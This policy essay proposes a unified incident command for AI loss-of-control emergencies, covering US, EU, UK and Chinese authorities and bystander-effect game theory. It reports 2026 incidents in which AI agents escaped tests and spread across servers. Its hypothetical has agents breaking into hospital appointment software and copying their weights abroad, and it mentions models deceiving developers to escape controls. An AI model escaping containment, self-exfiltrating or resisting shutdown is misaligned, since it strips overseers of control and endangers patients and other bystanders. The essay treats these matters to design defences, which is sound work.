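President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead it with him (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

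The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

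Clayton is the closest the United States has to a national lead for AI, but he has no known power to direct the response to an emergency. His position is like that of the Principal Federal Official during Katrina, whom the public took to be in command. If AI agents attacked a hospital network, reporters would probably call Clayton first, but the company would still decide whether to switch the agents off.

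One case shows how Clayton can use the position. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, fix its systems and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk (2026).

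A company that wants the government's goodwill has good reason to do as Clayton asks, so his lack of formal power may not matter in a case like this. It would matter more if he asked a company to stop its largest training run and the company believed its agents had already been contained. He could take the dispute to the president, but someone would have to find a legal basis for an order, possibly while the agents were still running.

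Michael, an under secretary of defense, is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems at AI laboratories. Clayton has said the Force is considering making reports mandatory. A company may already be legally required to report a cyber incident to CISA or the police. The key practices also ask it to share details voluntarily with specialist centers at NIST and the NSA, and a developer in California may also have to report to the state. Someone at the company has to brief all of these recipients during the emergency, so a single point of contact would help, as a single ordering point does at a wildfire.

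The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the department's task force as coordinating prosecutions and civil cases and keeping investigations from interfering with one another. That could prevent two prosecutors from making conflicting demands of a company. It could also make the company more cautious about what it tells Clayton's task force, because the department might prosecute it. The National Law Review already advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations so they can keep the findings confidential.

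### Voluntary promises and possible laws

The White House accord, which AI executives signed in late September, leaves control with the companies. Trump has called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for internal controls, and aims to have a board committee meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

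An auditor might have asked OpenAI why it kept a test open after the alert of 27 June, but auditors and board committees normally review decisions after managers have made them. None of the published dates is for naming a person who can stop agents at any hour. The accord also does nothing to settle disputes between companies that have signed it.

Gold Eagle, the group that works on software flaws found by AI, gives the government no new powers. CISA could order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous AI product, as it did with SolarWinds' software. That would protect the agencies but would not stop the copy at the developer. Prosecutors could ask a court to let them act on private computers, as they did after the Microsoft Exchange attacks.

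A 2026 bill in Congress on government shutdown of dangerous AI systems addresses this gap directly, but it gives nobody authority until it becomes law. According to The Vanguard USA, a separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Reporting is easier to agree on than shutdown because a mistaken report does little harm, whereas shutting down a model by mistake could interrupt a hospital or bank that depends on it.

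### California, Europe and China

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, one of the agencies that helped create ICS in the 1970s. The office therefore knows a great deal about commanding a shared emergency, but the law gives it no power to command the response to an AI incident.

A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, long after the attack had ended. The law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception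 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But these powers apply to products on the EU market. The act generally excludes research and testing before a model's release, when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

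In Britain, the technology department would presumably lead at first because it handles AI policy, and senior ministers would take over if the emergency spread. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, which could probably include an order to stop running an AI system. They can do this only if the event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security, and existing laws are inadequate. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, and they could not use them to switch off servers in another country.

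China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers risks from AI. Local governments handle smaller emergencies, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, leads the response to the most serious ones. Chinese emergency law allows the authorities to restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse. China therefore has the clearest rules on who could order AI operations to stop. Clear authority does not guarantee a good decision, however. During the Fukushima accident, Japan's prime minister had legal power over TEPCO but lacked reliable information about its reactors.

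The United States and China could use the channel they have agreed on for AI incidents to warn each other, but not to order each other's companies to stop.

### What researchers propose

Researchers have been asking for AI emergency plans since before the 2026 attacks, but they have mostly focused on what governments and companies should be able to do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the US government's ability to detect and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. These threats would involve different experts and agencies, which is a good reason not to put one commander in charge of all three. But the paper does not name who would make the decisions in each case.

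*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025) covers detecting a loss of control, escalating it and containing it. Escalation is the most relevant to command because it means passing a problem to someone with more authority. RAND does not settle which official would make the final decision.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, puts more weight on prevention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting where people use an AI system, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. Those limits would make an emergency less likely and easier to contain, but Apollo also does not say who would command the response if they failed. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that managing AI risks would help the United States keep its lead in the technology. It too focuses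 more on the government's ability to respond than on naming one person to give the orders.

Gruetzemacher (2026) comes closer to a system of command by requiring higher levels of authorization for more disruptive measures. Under such a rule, an on-call engineer might pause one test, a chief executive might shut down a whole family of models, and only a senior government official might order several companies to stop. Staff could take minor precautions at once, and nobody could cause a nationwide outage on their own judgment.

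The drawback is that the most serious emergencies would need approval from the people who are hardest to reach and know least about the systems. In July, OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Within that time, on a weekend, a senior official would have had to learn of the attack, understand it and decide what to do. For the rule to work that quickly, each level would need a named person and a deputy, and the plan would have to cover what happens if neither answers.

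## A unified command for an AI emergency, worked through

In this hypothetical case, an American developer is testing 300 AI agents at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, on servers rented from a cloud host. The agents have found a way onto the internet and broken into the systems of a company that runs appointment software for 40 hospitals. They have also copied their model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a hosting firm in a second country, where ten copies of the model are now running.

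No single organization can end this emergency. The developer can stop its tests, but the copies abroad can now run without its servers. The cloud host can suspend the developer's account. The appointment company can shut the agents out of its systems, but the quickest way to do so would also disconnect the hospitals. Only the foreign hosting firm, or a government with power over it, can switch off the copies abroad.

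### Who gets a seat

The developer meets the fire service's three criteria for joining the unified command: it has a legal role, people and money to contribute, and a risk of being sued. The cloud host also meets them, unlike the electric company in the Pasadena exercise, because the agents are running on its machines and it decides when to cut off a customer.

The appointment company qualifies for a seat because the agents are inside its systems. With a seat, it could ask for proof that every known copy of the agents was off before anyone restarted the tests. That would partly answer the complaint in TechRadar that current guidance leaves victims exposed. If the agents had broken into 500 companies, the victims would have to send one or two representatives.

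The US government should have one seat, probably held by a CISA official, with FBI agents working inside the response. That official would need authority to commit both agencies, since their aims can conflict. The second country's government gets a seat for decisions about servers on its territory, and it can represent the hosting firm there.

Everyone else advises. The hospitals deal with the liaison officer. Researchers who evaluate AI models and engineers from rival developers serve as technical specialists and have no vote.

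### Who does the work

The five commanders set objectives, such as stopping all known copies by four o'clock without interrupting emergency care. The staff below them could look like this:

| Function | Who fills it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operations chief | The developer's head of incident response, with deputies from the cloud host and the appointment company | The developer knows best how its agents work and how to stop them |
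| Planning chief | A CISA official | Someone outside the developer should keep the list of copies and accounts |
| Logistics chief | A manager from the cloud host | Responders need clean computers, secure phone lines and an AI model that will analyze an attack |
| Finance chief | An accountant from the developer, whose figures all the members can see | The developer pays the first bills |
| Safety officer | A hospital technology manager | This person can stop an action that would endanger patients |
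| Liaison officer | A second CISA official | CISA already has contacts in the sectors at risk |
| Information officer | A government spokesperson | The developer and the victim both have reputations to protect |

Giving operations to the developer is the riskiest choice here, because what its staff find may embarrass the company. But an outsider would spend the first hours learning how the test works. If another organization is in charge of planning, the developer cannot decide by itself that the list of copies is complete.

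Many of these people would already know the roles, because technology firms use a version of ICS when their services fail. Google based its system on ICS, according to its *Incident management guide*. An incident commander coordinates the response, an operations lead works on the fault, and a communications lead keeps everyone informed. O'Reilly's *Incident Response* explains that the work is divided because one person struggles both to resolve an incident, by restoring the service, and to manage it, by coordinating the teams and telling people what is happening.

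Fire commanders with more than a century of combined experience did some of the teaching themselves, in a guide for IT staff published by O'Reilly. In *Mastering Outages with Incident Command for DevOps*, a talk about learning from the fire department, Chapman (2019) drew on about 30 years in Silicon Valley, including six at Google.

Two of Google's habits would be especially useful in an AI emergency. Its engineers try to declare incidents "early and often", according to Google's *Incident Response*, whereas OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Google's engineers also keep a shared document on the state of the incident, usually in Google Docs. Google's *Managing Incidents* explains that the team that repairs Google Docs uses a different product, because Docs might be broken. Responders to an AI emergency have another reason to write their plan on a separate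 system, because agents inside the network might read it.

Technology firms have much less practice at commanding an incident together. Great Circle Associates' *Area Command* (2026), by a former head of incident management at Slack, describes half a dozen incidents running at once on an ordinary weekday, each with its own commander. The commanders could usually settle conflicts among themselves, for example by giving priority to the more severe incident. But they all worked for one company, and two companies may rate the same incident differently. NIST, NSA and CISA tell each operator to set its own severity scores, and they have left further work on scoring for the future.

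### Why the parties should name one person

Suppose any one of the organizations could stop all the agents. Each would benefit from the stop, but the one that acted would suffer for it, perhaps by losing work or angering a customer. Diekmann (1985) studied this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Let *b* be the value to each of *n* organizations of preventing the harm, and let *c* be the cost of acting, which is smaller than *b*. An organization that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. One that waits gets *b* if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does. Call *q* the chance that any one organization waits. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all the organizations have the same *q* and none can do better by always acting or always waiting:

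*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that all of them wait is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| Cost of acting as a share of the benefit | Nobody acts, two parties | Three parties | Five parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 42% |

Adding organizations makes failure more likely in this game, even though there are more of them to help. The parties can also duplicate work. With five parties and a cost of 0.1, two or more act about 72 percent of the time. In the hypothetical case, the host might wipe a server while the developer was still using it to trace the copies abroad.

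Naming a commander can solve both problems, because the others know that they can wait and the commander knows that nobody else will act. But the commander may be asleep when the call comes, so there should also be a deputy. If each of them misses one call in 20, both will miss the same call one time in 400, provided their failures are unrelated. They should therefore not depend on the same phone network.

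The figures rest on strong assumptions. All the organizations have the same costs and benefits, know about the emergency, care only about their own results, and decide at the same moment without talking. One action is also enough to prevent the harm. In the hypothetical case, stopping the agents takes several actions, and the organizations can call one another. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players could communicate freely. Naming a commander is one way for the organizations to coordinate before the emergency.

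Experiments support some of the theory. Darley and Latané, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had people overhear what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Those who thought others could hear it too were slower to report it. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play a game in which any victim of a theft could pay to recover everyone's money. A victim paid 47 percent of the time in groups of two and 24 percent of the time in groups of five.

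But the groups of five were not significantly less likely to get their money back. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, the opposite of the prediction. Some people also prefer to do the good deed themselves. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), between 15 and 36 percent of subjects did, depending on its cost and whether others would know. The rise from 1 to 5.6 percent is therefore a poor forecast. There is better evidence that each member of a larger group is less likely to volunteer.

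In some groups, Przepiorka and Diekmann also gave one victim a lower cost of acting than the rest. That person usually acted, and became more reliable with practice. In an AI emergency, it may be hard to tell which organization that is. The developer can stop its agents with the least effort, but it may have the most to lose by admitting that they escaped. Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that appointing a leader also solves the problem, provided that the others accept the leader's authority.

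Being appointed leader seems to change how people behave. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) staged a choking fit during a group task. The designated leaders were quite likely to help, while most of the subordinates did not. A company's duty officer might still hesitate because, unlike the students in the experiment, they have lawyers to consult.

The same research suggests that an alert should go to everyone who needs the information but name the person who has to act on it. In a study described by the British Psychological Society, when a loudspeaker told everyone that somebody needed help, people were less likely to help in groups of five than in groups of two. A message to every company's security address could have a similar effect.

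### Minutes to a stop

Organizations that can see one another have a further reason to delay. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) describes players who each decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will volunteer. In an emergency, somebody may then act, but too late.

The table below compares asking each organization in turn with using authority that they delegated beforehand. The minutes are illustrative.

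| Action | Asking in turn | Authority delegated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ends its tests | 45, while an engineer looks for an executive | 2, automatically |
| The cloud host suspends other accounts used by the agents | 60, while lawyers read the contract | 10 |
| The appointment company disconnects and hospitals switch to paper | 40 | 15 |
| The second country has the copies switched off | 120 | 45 |
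| Time until the last stop | 265 | 47, with the last three actions at the same time |

Most of the time saved comes from shorter steps. Even if the organizations with delegated authority acted one after another, they would need only 72 minutes. The second country is the weakest point. If it still took two hours, the total would be 122 minutes however well the Americans had prepared.

If the ten copies doubled every half hour, there would be about 30 after 47 minutes and about 4,600 after 265. Real agents might spread more slowly or not at all. A delay of 265 minutes is plausible. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI took 334 minutes to go from an alert to the first shutdowns, even though it needed no other company's permission.

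### What the parties would agree beforehand

The head of each organization would sign a delegation of authority for a duty commander and a deputy. The developer's commander could end any test, cut off access to a model for 12 hours and spend, for example, $5 million. The host's commander could suspend any account that the operations chief had linked to the agents. Neither commander could approve a restart, because that can wait until senior managers are awake.

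The appointment company could not have signed anything in advance, because nobody knew it would be the victim. Cloud hosts and software suppliers could put the main terms into their ordinary contracts. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop on AI incidents wanted contracts to cover audit rights and evidence sharing, partly because the records and the means of repair may belong to different suppliers. A victim with no such contract could sign a one-page delegation during the first call, and would keep full control of its own systems until it did.

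The tie-breaker needs different rules for different decisions. Any member could order the developer to stop its tests, without a vote. If each of the five members wrongly wanted a stop in 10 percent of cases, independently of the others, at least one would wrongly order a stop in 41 percent of cases. That rate may be tolerable for a test that the developer can run again, but it would be far too high for disconnecting hospitals.

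For stops that affect outsiders, the members would have ten minutes to agree. If they did not, CISA's commander would decide, much as a Federal On-Scene Coordinator does in an oil spill. The companies could accept this by contract, but Congress would have to pass a law to bind a company that refused to join. The second country's government would keep the final say over its own territory.

The first stops should be automatic. An operator can place canaries, which are decoy files or accounts that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, and pause the test when an agent uses one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares such mechanisms to the rules that halt stock trading in a crash and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, and recommends that the AI also be disconnected if the mechanism itself fails. The stop should also leave evidence intact. The Vanguard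 USA reports that the federal guidance calls for preserving model weights and test environments to the extent an investigation requires.

Gruetzemacher would use automatic stops mainly for accidents, in which the danger ends once people separate the systems involved. He reserves his rising levels of authorization for an AI that is deliberately resisting control. Responders may not know at first which kind they face, but they can start with the automatic stop either way and treat any agent that works around it as an adversary.

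An order that affects bystanders should expire after perhaps four hours unless the commanders renew it and record why. A stop on the agents themselves should last until technical staff have checked that it is safe to lift, because if it expired by default, the agents could start again while people were still arguing. The review should cover whether the evidence still justifies the stop. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" first.

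The commanders would also need independent engineers to advise them, as the government did at the Macondo well. These engineers should sign confidentiality agreements in advance and see the developer's raw records as soon as the operations chief does. At least some should come from universities, national laboratories or nonprofit evaluators rather than from the developer's rivals.

The developer would pay the response costs at first and could later recover money from anyone who shared the blame. An industry fund would pay while nobody knew whose agents were responsible. A company that followed a written order in good faith would not be liable for the results, but it would remain liable for any carelessness that caused the emergency. These rules would make people more willing to act. In Diekmann's game with five parties, lowering the cost of acting from half the benefit to a tenth reduces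 the chance that nobody acts from 42 percent to 5.6 percent.

Finally, the members would practice together. CISA's first joint exercise on AI incidents brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. It focused on threats to the security of AI systems and the systems connected to them. An exercise for the hypothetical case would have to include the hospitals, a foreign official, and the executives who signed the delegations. Some exercises should start at night without warning, and some should turn out to be false alarms.

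### Objections to an AI incident commander

Agents can act faster than people can meet, however the commanders are organized, and the developer's automatic stop cannot reach copies on somebody else's servers. But an emergency made up of fast actions can still last for hours. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and a commander who was ready in 15 minutes could have affected most of it. If an attack did all its damage in five minutes, only decisions that people had made beforehand and built into the software would help.

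The developer's conflict of interest is harder to remove. Its staff might describe the agents as contained because they wanted that to be true or wanted to limit the company's liability. Excluding the developer would solve this but lose the people who understand the system, so it is better to let the developer do the work while others keep the records, check the evidence and share the decision to restart. The company could still hide a log that nobody else knew about. Penalties for concealing evidence would help, as would having an outside auditor hold automatic copies of the main logs.

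Halts can hurt people who have nothing to do with the agents, so one way to judge a halt is to compare expected losses. If the agents might do $10 million of harm and pausing a test costs $50,000, a 1 percent chance that the danger is real is enough to justify the pause. If disconnecting the hospitals would do $4 million of harm, the chance has to be above 40 percent. Nobody can put an exact price on a delayed surgery, but the gap is large enough that a computer can pause the test automatically, while a person should decide whether to disconnect the hospitals.

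Preparation can also reduce the harm from a disconnection. A hospital that has practiced working on paper for a morning will suffer less. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about much larger shutdowns of power or communications, and adds that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable.

An official might use emergency powers to punish a company that had criticized the government, or to help its competitor. A short list of permitted orders, written reasons, early expiry and a quick appeal to a court would limit this abuse. Outside investigation afterward would also help. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. These safeguards are incomplete, because governments can renew temporary powers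 repeatedly. A command based on contracts would be less open to this abuse because members could leave, but the most reckless developer might never join.

Serious AI emergencies may also be too rare to keep a team in practice. If a company holds four exercises a year and eight people take turns as commander, each person leads only one exercise every two years. Companies can give them more practice by using the same roles for ordinary outages, as California's firefighters use ICS at house fires, and for near-misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. This keeps individual skills fresh but gives less practice with calls between companies, so even the smallest exercise should include those calls.

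No commander has authority across borders, and a treaty creating one is unlikely. Each country could instead keep its own commander and agree on a common time to act. Gruetzemacher proposes negotiating procedures for cross-border shutdowns in advance. In the hypothetical case, the two governments would need a contact available at any hour, a standard form of evidence and a local law that allows a quick shutdown. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry a shutdown request.

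If the second country refused, the American commanders could not lawfully switch off the servers there. They could still cancel the passwords and keys that the copies had stolen, ask network companies to block the copies' traffic, and warn likely victims. But the copies would keep running, and the responders would have to defend against them for a long time.
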